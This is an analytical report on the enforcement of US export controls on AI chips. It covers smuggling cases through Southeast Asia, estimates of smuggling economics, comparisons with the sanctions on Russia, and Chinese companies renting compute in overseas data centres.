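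BIS did not put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's estimate that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. No court has found that any of this hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

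Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reported. A wish to keep the investigation secret cannot explain the delay after June 2025, because Megaspeed knew about it by then. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed may not have cut off all its supplies. Reuters found shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from several suppliers between 2024 and 2026.

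There is also a dispute over whether the listing covers foreign-made chips. A former National Security Council official argues that the listing omits the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The omission would matter because TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading and says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

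Journalists, not officials, uncovered the most recent case. In November 2026 Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese financing documents to identify a server rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre. The rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it had required written promises not to resell and did not know how the rack reached Shanghai.

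*Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Nvidia's chief executive had argued that racks of this type were too big and heavy to smuggle easily. Someone managed to smuggle one, though at about 2.5 H100e a chip it adds only 180 H100e to China's compute. The data centre has links to a former Megaspeed executive, but Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed diverted the rack.

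The table compares how long the trade ran in five cases before someone stopped or exposed it. It includes two more prosecutions, one in California and one in Florida.

| Case | Amount | When the trade ran | What stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million exported or attempted (admitted) | October 2024 to May 2025 | First goods stopped in February 2025 |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China (alleged) | From about October 2023 | Arrests in March 2026 |
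| California server dealer | More than $300 million (alleged) | 2023 to 2024 | Arrest in October 2026 |
| Florida group | 400 A100s sent to China (alleged) | September 2023 to November 2025 | Arrests in November 2025 |
| Gigabyte rack | 72 Blackwell chips | After late 2025 | Press report in November 2026 |

In the Supermicro and Florida cases, the alleged schemes lasted more than two years before anyone was arrested. The California dealer was arrested almost two years after the last alleged shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. A lawyer quoted by Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, expects current investigations to take several years to produce charges. The cases that reached court in 2026 are therefore mostly evidence about smuggling from 2023 to 2025, and provide little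 evidence of whether it has since grown or shrunk.

### What a case can show

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes the same route in four federal cases, in which shell companies buy the chips and false paperwork hides their destination. Several of the cases also involve stops in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. A proved case shows that a route exists, but not how many other shipments used it.

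The number of cases is even less informative, because it rises with both smuggling and enforcement. Suppose smugglers make 100 large shipments in one year and officials detect 10% of them, which gives 10 cases. The next year, BIS hires more investigators, and officials detect 25% of 60 shipments, which gives 15 cases. Cases have risen by 50% even though smuggling has fallen by 40%. Since BIS is about to get more money and staff, a rise in cases over the next few years would be weak evidence that the controls are failing.

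American court cases also probably under-represent smuggling routes that bypass the United States, though nobody knows by how much. Prosecutors need a defendant, a company or goods within American reach. Hao Global bought its chips in the United States, and many of the Supermicro servers were assembled there. A server that a Taiwanese company builds and sells to a Malaysian buyer may never enter the United States, although the same export rules cover it. The Gigabyte rack appears to have been one of these, and Gigabyte said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

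Court papers also describe smuggling attempts that failed. In a case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers, most with restricted chips, for $170 million in October 2023 and claimed that the buyers were in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later attempt to order 500 servers also failed. Estimates of smuggling don't include these chips, but if the allegations are true, the controls kept them out of China.

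### What BIS has to work with

BIS had about $191 million a year for writing rules, reviewing licences and investigating violations. According to testimony in February 2026, only 11 of its officers were checking end users abroad. The servers in the Supermicro case are worth about 13 times that budget. Inspections can also fail to show where chips are. Prosecutors allege that the broker helped deceive a Commerce Department officer at a December 2025 inspection, after the real servers had gone to China.

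Congress has since approved another $44 million and new posts for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to Gerut. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027 and 1,077 positions, about twice the current workforce. The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. If it works, it would give BIS information that inspectors cannot collect by hand. In late November, several export-control bills were being added to the annual defence bill.

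Published totals for penalties and other recoveries range from $278 million to nearly $420 million, depending on the period and what they count. The higher figure is Gerut's, for the 12 months to May 2026. Two settlements account for at least $347 million of it, and neither concerned AI chips. In one, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million over technology that went to a Chinese university.

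Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of about $252 million. Mondaq (2026) explains that the company had sent machines to a subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and testing, then on to the Chinese foundry SMIC, without a licence. The company had reasoned that the work done in Korea was enough to make the machines Korean. BIS replied that this test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules. The company made the 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, so the penalty came more than three and a half years after the last one.

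The government also says that its penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. This figure is a poor measure of smuggling, because a single large settlement can dominate a year's total. In 2023, under Biden, BIS imposed its largest penalty ever, $300 million, on the disk-drive maker Seagate.

### Whether smuggling pays

Someone who buys servers to resell in China must weigh the markup against the chance that officials will seize the goods and the chance of punishment later. For each dollar spent on servers:

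expected profit = (1 − s)(1 + m) − 1 − p·k

Here m is the markup, s is the share of goods that officials seize, p is the chance of punishment, and k is the penalty as a multiple of the goods' value. The Applied Materials penalty was the legal maximum of twice the value, so k was 2. Exyte, a German engineering company that reported itself, paid a $1.5 million penalty over goods worth about $2.85 million, so k was about 0.5.

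The table gives the markup at which smuggling breaks even if k is 2. It leaves out the costs of transport, brokers and prison.

| Chance of punishment | Nothing seized | 20% seized | 50% seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 38% | 120% |
| 25% | 50% | 88% | 200% |
| 50% | 100% | 150% | 300% |

The actual markup can be very high. A server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China in October 2026. If it cost $300,000 abroad (eight chips at about $25,000 each, plus the rest of the machine), the markup was 200%. If the price abroad had risen to $450,000, the markup was still 100%. Several middlemen may have to share the markup.

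Seizures seem to be rare. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be worth nearly $12 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. Officials kept roughly $100 million of goods from leaving in the Hao Global case, and Malaysian customs seized about $25 million worth in 2026. Together, these come to about 1% of the estimated total. Some seizures may have gone unreported, but the "nothing seized" column is probably the most accurate.

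The chance of punishment is probably below 25%, because Epoch AI's detection rate of about a quarter includes smuggling that only journalists have uncovered, and many of those cases never lead to charges. With these numbers, a 100% markup leaves a large expected profit.

However, seizures can be costly for an individual network. Only about $50 million of the $160 million of goods in the Hao Global case seems to have reached China. A smuggler who had paid for all the goods and lost more than two-thirds of them would need a markup of over 200% on the rest to break even, before any penalty.

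Fines may not deter a broker whose shell company has no assets. Prison might, since conspiracy to violate the export-control law carries up to 20 years. But *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips. At a 25% chance of punishment, that is an expected three months in prison. This is only one sentence, and courts may be harsher in larger cases, but none of those in the table had produced a reported sentence.

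Large companies have more to lose from illegal sales. A server maker can be fined twice the value of those sales, its shareholders can sue, as Supermicro's have, and it depends on Nvidia for future chips. The controls therefore probably deter smuggling mainly by making established companies refuse suspicious orders, as one did in the alleged Thai scheme. Smugglers then have to spend time finding a careless or complicit seller.

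### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

American officials can inspect a warehouse abroad only if the local government cooperates. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million), whose papers described them as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The Associated Press reported that officials linked that shipment and the 30 servers they seized in October to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

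The two seizures show that Malaysia enforces the permit rule at least sometimes. They are small compared with the gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025, though part of that gap may have an innocent explanation. The Gigabyte rack also arrived in Malaysia after the permit rule began, and if it went on to China without a permit, nobody stopped it.

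The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that the Malaysian government admits it lacks specific laws against physically re-exporting chips. This admission is hard to reconcile with the permit rule and the seizures. A more obvious weakness is that the government lacks information about who buys and uses the chips. The trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, so that officials can monitor who uses the chips and prevent unauthorised exports. The government has also told data centres with advanced chips to follow the American rules of November 2026, but it is too early to judge whether they do.

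Singaporean officials took part in the Megaspeed inspection, and Singapore's own investigation continues. Many goods invoiced in Singapore never enter the country, so investigators there have to get much of their evidence from company records.

Taiwan has the most to inspect because TSMC makes most of the chips there and companies such as Gigabyte build them into servers. Taiwanese investigators searched the homes of six people in connection with the Supermicro case. Supermicro denies reports that investigators also raided its offices, and says it gave them access voluntarily. In September 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China. These cases could add some of the evidence missing from the American record, because Taiwanese prosecutors can reach local sellers whose goods never pass through the United States.

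### Whether enforcement can keep up

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that fast-growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce. It says the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and concludes that people will get around any single point of control. The figures on markups and staffing support much of this. A few officers cannot follow millions of chips, and the profits will keep attracting new smugglers after prosecutors catch others.

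Chatham House gives no measure of how fast the grey market is growing, and the rate cannot be worked out from the court cases. It also accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. The controls can do this without stopping every shipment.

Enforcement has had some effect on supply. Prosecutors say they kept about $100 million of chips from leaving in one case, and company checks allegedly blocked a $170 million order in another. Nvidia stopped selling to the largest buyer in Southeast Asia within weeks of a request for its records. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without Nvidia's support.

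The price of chips in China is probably a better guide to enforcement than the number of arrests. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, competition would push the price down towards the foreign price plus the cost and risk of smuggling. An H200 server at two or three times the foreign price suggests that smugglers cannot meet demand, or that the risks are greater than the seizures imply. The price gap also gives smugglers a reason to keep trying, and tighter enforcement can widen it, which raises the reward for each server that gets through.

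## Enforcement and rerouting in the controls on Russia

Court cases show how AI chip smugglers work, but the controls on Russia provide better evidence of how much trade a particular enforcement step stops. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several other governments restricted exports of the same kinds of electronics to Russia. The EU adopted most of its bans by mid-March. Over the next two years, the EU's list of banned goods grew only slightly, while governments closed transit routes and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled the payments.

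### How much of the lost trade came back

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) used monthly records of EU and UK exports from 2017 to 2023 in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*. By the end of 2022 the EU had restricted at least some of the goods in 2,182 six-digit customs codes. Their triple-difference method compares how exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the bans, both to Russia and to the rest of the world. Exports of dual-use goods to Russia fell by 70% relative to unsanctioned goods, or by 40% when estimated with Poisson regression.

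The paper also covers Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. EU and UK exports of dual-use goods to these three countries rose by 38% relative to exports of unsanctioned goods. With Poisson regression the rise is only 5% and not statistically significant, so the 38% rise probably comes mostly from small trade flows.

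A large percentage rise in sales to three small economies can be a small amount of money. The table compares the rise in dollars with the lost direct trade. The figures come from Chupilkin and colleagues, are adjusted for inflation, and cover March to December of 2022 and 2023 relative to the same months of 2017 to 2021.

| Change in exports ($ billion) | Dual-use goods | Industrial goods | Luxury goods |
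|---|---|---|---|
| EU, UK and US exports to Russia | −30.4 | −12.3 | −14.1 |
| EU, UK and US exports to the three neighbours | +1.7 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia | +5.6 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| Chinese and Turkish exports to the three neighbours | +0.2 | +0.9 | +9.2 |
| Net change | −22.9 | −4.7 | +3.5 |
| Share of the loss replaced | 25% | 62% | 125% |

Even if all the extra goods sent to the three neighbours had reached Russia, rerouted Western goods would have replaced only about 6% of the lost dual-use trade. Chinese and Turkish companies replaced another 18% by selling to Russia directly. The lost luxury trade appears to have been more than replaced, but people in Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic probably bought some of the extra $9.2 billion in goods themselves.

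The table leaves out Western goods that reached Russia through Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates, so it understates rerouting. It also measures trade in dollars, and prices rose. If Chinese companies had sold Russia $10 billion of dual-use goods per year before the war and $14.3 billion per year after it began (invented totals), a 43% price rise would account for the whole increase. The bans did not cause all of the $30.4 billion loss. Western exports of unsanctioned goods to Russia also fell by $14 billion, partly because many companies left the country voluntarily.

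Some products were also easier to reroute than the averages suggest. In more than 450 product codes, extra exports to the three neighbours replaced over half of the lost direct sales. For laptops, the extra exports exceeded the lost sales.

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, extended the evidence to 2024 with a similar method. Direct EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 73%, and exports of high-priority goods, the ones most useful for weapons, fell by 93%. China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose by 74%, and Turkey's roughly quadrupled.

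Ito also tested rerouting more directly, by checking if a country that bought more of a product from the EU then sold more of it to Russia. Ito found a weak link. In most cases, a 1% rise in imports from the EU went with a 0.02% to 0.03% rise in exports to Russia. Ito concludes that Russia mostly switched suppliers, which agrees with the table. But the test relies on the transit country's own import records, so it can't detect goods that never arrived there.

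### Goods that never arrived

Trucks from the EU to Central Asia usually drive through Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues compared what EU countries and the UK recorded sending to the three neighbours with what the neighbours recorded receiving. Before 2022 the two records matched closely for a typical product. The ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports then fell by about 46% relative to other destinations, and more than $2 billion of goods a year were missing from the neighbours' import records. For one code of vehicle parts, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded 89% to 110% of what European exporters reported before 2022, and 30% in 2022.

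About half of the abnormal exports to the three countries seem to have disappeared this way. The method is cheap because the goods don't have to travel to Kazakhstan and back. New routes appeared within two to four months of the bans.

In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Missing trade in those goods then shrank relative to missing trade in unsanctioned goods, but didn't stop. Missing trade in industrial and luxury goods, which the ban did not cover, did not decline similarly. This comparison is fairly good evidence that the ban had an effect, but officials had also publicly identified this method of evasion by then, and some dealers may have stopped for that reason.

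### Critical electronics: volumes, routes and prices

Western governments keep a common list of 50 product codes that matter most to Russia's weapons industry, from integrated circuits to machine tools. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports under these codes. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so the institute uses other countries' reported exports to Russia.

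*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's CHP imports fell by more than half for an extended period, even though the war increased Russia's need for them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the invasion to around 75%.

Integrated circuits were harder to replace. Russia had bought most of its supply from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, so Russian buyers seem to have stocked up before the invasion with two months' worth of extra purchases. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its sales hardly made up for the loss of the Dutch ones alone. A later edition, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), shows the same for bare processors (code 854231). Hong Kong, not mainland China, took over from the Western suppliers,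 which suggests that Hong Kong dealers were reselling Western products.

These records miss some trade. Bruegel estimated in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* that Russia's imports of controlled battlefield goods had returned to near their pre-invasion level, far above the KSE Institute's newer figures. Risinger and colleagues say that Russian customs transaction records show considerably more trade than partner countries report, especially from China and Hong Kong, but that the Russian records are incomplete after 2023. Imports therefore probably fell by less than half.

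KSE Institute's *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) estimates that about 67% of these imports come from producers outside the countries that imposed controls, up from 55% in 2023. The remaining third would be goods that Western companies made at home or abroad.

Russia also pays more, though estimates of how much more vary enormously:

- Risinger and Hilgenstock compare what Russia pays China for listed goods with what China's other customers pay. The premium reached about 300% in 2025, which means four times the price. Compared with the world price, Russia's premium across all its suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war.
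- *From sanctions to price surges*, by Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland, follows prices over time. According to RBC-Ukraine's *China hikes prices for Russian military industry*, Chinese prices for controlled goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, and 9% for other buyers.
- Chupilkin and colleagues found that Chinese prices to Russia rose by 11% for dual-use goods and 17% for industrial goods, relative to unsanctioned goods and up to the end of 2023.

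Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same products, so the controls don't account for all of the 300%. The 11% and 17% probably understate the effect, because Chinese sellers may also have raised their prices for unsanctioned goods. The 87% is the most useful estimate here because it measures a change over most of the war and has a comparison group.

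### What happened after the threat to banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the US Treasury impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions involving Russia's military industry (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia's Military-Industrial Base*). Secondary sanctions punish companies in third countries for dealing with the target. A bank would lose far more by being cut off from the American financial system than it could earn from Russian customers.

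Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia then delayed or refused payments related to Russia. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, found in customs data that Russia's imports through third countries rose in 2023 and collapsed in 2024 in nearly every sector. This would be consistent with the threat of secondary sanctions having worked, but incomplete Russian records after 2023 would produce the same pattern.

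India is the clearest single case. Its monthly sales to Russia of one group of listed goods, which includes electronic components and digital cameras, were $1–10 million in 2023, then rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July the deputy US Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed such trade. By September sales were back to $7 million.

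Risinger and colleagues use this to illustrate the power of the threat, and the speed of the fall supports their interpretation. But the evidence covers only one country and one group of goods, and the two governments were also trying to balance their trade at the time. Russian buyers may also have found the same goods elsewhere.

The price evidence is less favourable. If the executive order had made Chinese supplies much harder to pay for, the premium Russia paid would probably have jumped in early 2024, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise. Chinese sellers may have absorbed the extra cost, or the payments may have moved to small banks with no American business to lose.

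Chupilkin and colleagues found indirect evidence, from before the order, that banks restrain rerouting. Exporters of some products usually ask for a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the goods have shipped. Both banks involved must check the customer. Relative to unsanctioned goods, EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's three neighbours rose by 21% for products where letters of credit are common and by 55% for products where they are rare.

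The threat also has political limits, because the Chinese government and its largest banks matter far more to Western economies than a trading company in Bishkek does. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that European governments know about China's role but hesitate to impose major sanctions on the country for fear of retaliation.

### Earlier sanctions

Haidar (2017), in *Sanctions and export deflection*, studied the reverse case, restrictions on what a country sells rather than what it buys. The United States, the EU, Canada and Australia imposed sanctions on Iran's non-oil exports in March 2008. Using 1.81 million customs transactions from 2006 to 2011, Haidar found that Iranian exporters redirected two-thirds of the lost export value to countries without sanctions. Larger exporters redirected more. Exporters were more likely to turn to countries where they already had customers, and they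 had to cut their prices.

The two-thirds figure does not apply to chip controls, because an Iranian carpet maker can look for buyers in almost any country, while a company that wants advanced AI chips has only a handful of possible sellers. The result on existing customers is more relevant, because chip smugglers have also relied on companies with established supply relationships.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia and 37 other countries exchanged sanctions and counter-sanctions. Crozet and Hinz (2020), in *Friendly fire*, estimated that this cost the Western countries $42 billion in exports by the end of 2015. Most of the loss was in products that Russia's retaliation did not target. They attribute it mainly to country risk, the higher chance that a deal with a Russian customer would go wrong. Their 2017 draft had emphasised financial sanctions that disrupted trade finance, which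 fits the later evidence on banks. They measured lost sales, not rerouting, so the study is mostly a warning that a control can stop trade well beyond the products it lists.

Sanctions can also increase trade before they start, because buyers stockpile in advance. Chupilkin and colleagues cite evidence of this from a 2019 study by Sylvanus Afesorgbor, which compared threatened with imposed sanctions, but argue that the 2022 bans came too suddenly for stockpiling. The jump in Dutch chip sales in December 2021 suggests that some Russian buyers stockpiled anyway.

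### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Both trades use transit hubs where local authorities enforce American rules only in part or not at all. Hong Kong serves both, and its government says it will apply only United Nations sanctions, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026). Malaysia is also a hub for both. Its sales to Russia of one group of mechanical and optical parts peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and fell below $1 million in most months of 2025.

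In both cases, comparing exporters' and importers' customs records pointed to rerouting. Goods bound for Kazakhstan are missing from the importer's records, while the servers from Malaysia are missing from the exporter's. An analyst who looked only for shipments that failed to arrive would have missed the Malaysian gap.

Unlike AI processors, most chips in Russian weapons are cheap, ordinary parts, such as microcontrollers, that companies also put into cars and household appliances. Gerut reports that the world buys nearly a trillion chips a year, a small percentage of them AI processors, and that Ukrainian officials had counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons. A dealer can fit thousands of such parts into a parcel, and no manufacturer can trace them all.

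StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million of critical goods between 2024 and February 2025. That averages about $1 million each, roughly the price of three servers with eight H200s. Moving the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would take about 2,500 such companies. Smugglers of AI servers need large orders, large payments and a few big suppliers, so banks and manufacturers have more chances to notice them. But one successful scheme can deliver a large share of the total.

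Finding other suppliers is also much harder for AI chips. Chinese and Turkish companies replaced about three times as much of Russia's lost dual-use trade as Western goods rerouted through the three neighbours did. China has no outside supplier of comparable size for advanced AI chips, though it can make far more of its own than Russia can.

Western companies also had less reason to keep selling to Russia than Nvidia had to keep selling to China. Even before the war, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of Western companies' exports of the listed goods, whereas China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue while the H20 was on sale. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed just within the limits, but no one weakened a machine tool for Russia in the same way.

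## Renting restricted chips in other countries

AI developers can train models on chips in another country, whereas Russia had to bring chips home by some route to put them in missiles. Engineers in Beijing can send data and instructions to servers in Malaysia and get back a finished model. Controls on shipments can therefore move data centres from one country to another while Chinese companies keep using about as much compute as before.

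### How rental works

BIS's licence requirement also applies to Chinese-owned companies abroad, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs a licence to buy H100s for a building in Malaysia. But a Singaporean or American company could buy the chips, install them there and rent them to ByteDance, and until November 2026 US rules generally allowed this. BIS had advised since 2009 that cloud services were not exports, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

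According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, BIS could still have attached conditions to the chips before they were exported, but it did not. Renting from a data centre inside the United States was also legal, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export.

Tan describes two deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud company. At 2.5 H100e a chip, the deals cover roughly 6,000 and 37,500 H100e.

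In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners, and such training had risen steadily since the United States restricted the H20 in April, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. The Financial Times relied on two people with direct knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). This is decent evidence that the practice existed, but it doesn't measure how much compute was involved.

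The timing suggests that the H20 ban pushed training abroad, but China's own restrictions also gave companies a reason to use Nvidia's chips elsewhere. The Chinese government told companies to stop ordering the chips and reportedly barred ByteDance from using them in new data centres in China. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled chips before the American bans, kept training in China.

Some developers carried their data abroad instead of sending it over a network. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built models in data centres there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry replied that its law did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions.

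### How much Chinese companies rent

No cloud company publishes how much compute it rents to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, and none would say. Researchers have instead estimated it by adding up known projects or working down from the world's total stock of chips.

ChinaTalk took the first approach for its median estimate of 1,026,000 H100e around the end of 2025. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, affects the result most. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is known. Other ranges cover Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and rentals from American, European and other Asian data centres. ChinaTalk then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals and ran a Monte Carlo simulation over all the ranges.

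That multiplier is the weakest assumption, because there is no good evidence for choosing between 1.2 and 2. If the known projects came to 700,000 H100e (an invented figure), a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and 2 would give 1.4 million.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), first published on The Substrate, uses both approaches to get a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out their chips leaves about 16 million, and then removing the compute that cloud companies set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King ended up with about 9 million that anyone could rent.

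The upper bound assumes that Chinese companies rent every available chip, which King doesn't believe. King says the true figure is probably near the lower bound of 670,000, the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. This total assumes that the reports are accurate and that the chips are already running. If some reports describe planned capacity, Chinese companies could be renting fewer than 670,000.

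King and ChinaTalk both rely heavily on the same press coverage, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on the needs of Chinese models, gives only a total, which could also come from less rental and more smuggling.

In the newest figures, from October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The table compares the estimates, with shares calculated from each source's own total.

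| Estimate | Remote compute (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, chips sold to the end of 2025 | 670,000 to 9 million | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk, about the end of 2025 | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 2.8 million | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | about 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

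Together, the second and third rows imply that remote compute hardly grew in 2026, which is unlikely given how much companies were building in Southeast Asia. Either ChinaTalk's multiplier is too high or the Institute for Progress counts rentals more strictly. The 2027 forecast also assumes that companies finish announced projects on time and that Nvidia can supply the chips.

Estimates of how much rental adds to China's own compute depend on whether the base includes smuggled chips. IAPS says 670,000 rented H100e would raise China's compute by about 60%, which implies a base of about 1.1 million. That is close to Epoch AI's count of legal imports and Chinese production, which excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's base of 1.8 million includes smuggled chips, and the same rentals would add 37% to it.

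ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay on a long network connection. A reader objected that distance from the data centre doesn't prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier. The reader is probably right. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and only the starting data and the finished model have to travel between there and China. The reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and the hard drives also describe companies training abroad.

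Some of this rental would have happened without the controls, because ByteDance has a large business outside China and needs servers near its foreign users. None of these estimates separates out the rental that the controls caused. If a third of the million H100e would have been abroad regardless, the controls moved about 670,000 abroad.

### Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours

The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that about 75% of China's overseas AI compute will be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026. Investment there has boomed. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance put more than $25 billion into Malaysia's data centres, mainly in Johor, in the 18 months to March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. Thailand has more than 60 data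 centres running and about 30 under construction. In May 2026 its investment board approved three projects worth 913 billion baht, more than the total value of all 36 applications in 2025.

The boom has other causes too. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was short of land, water and energy, and Malaysia benefited, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Regional cooperation crucial as Southeast Asia’s AI boom accelerates*. The first chip controls came three years later. The same article says that the largest cloud companies had invested more than $50 billion in the region by early 2026.

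Tan says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the compute on contracts of five to seven years. But *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, is building two Malaysian data centres for OpenAI, and that Meta has agreed to rent chips from Firmus's sites in the region. Investment totals also include land, buildings and ordinary servers, so using them to measure Chinese rental assumes that the money buys AI chips and that Chinese companies use those chips.

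Electricity use provides a rough check on the estimates. Three-quarters of a million H100e would draw about 750 megawatts before cooling if the chips were all H100s, and less with Blackwell chips, which do more work per watt. All of Singapore's data centres together have an estimated capacity of 1.6 gigawatts across more than 70 sites, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Chinese rental on this scale is therefore possible, but it would need several very large sites. Satellite images and power contracts could reveal those sites, but not who uses the chips.

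### The case for allowing rental and the case against

Supporters of rental point to the revenue, and Nvidia contends that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had $104 billion in sales in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, though that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China. If the United States makes its chips troublesome to own, data centres in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese ones. Tan accepts that the danger is not immediate, because Chinese companies have very few AI chips to spare for export.

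Another argument is that Chinese developers who rent from American cloud companies might reveal what they are doing, because American surveillance law lets the government collect information from those companies about foreigners abroad. The government gets no such information from a chip in a Shanghai data centre. However, CNAS (2026) notes that cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government. The argument is also much weaker when the operator is Malaysian, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because Washington can see less there.

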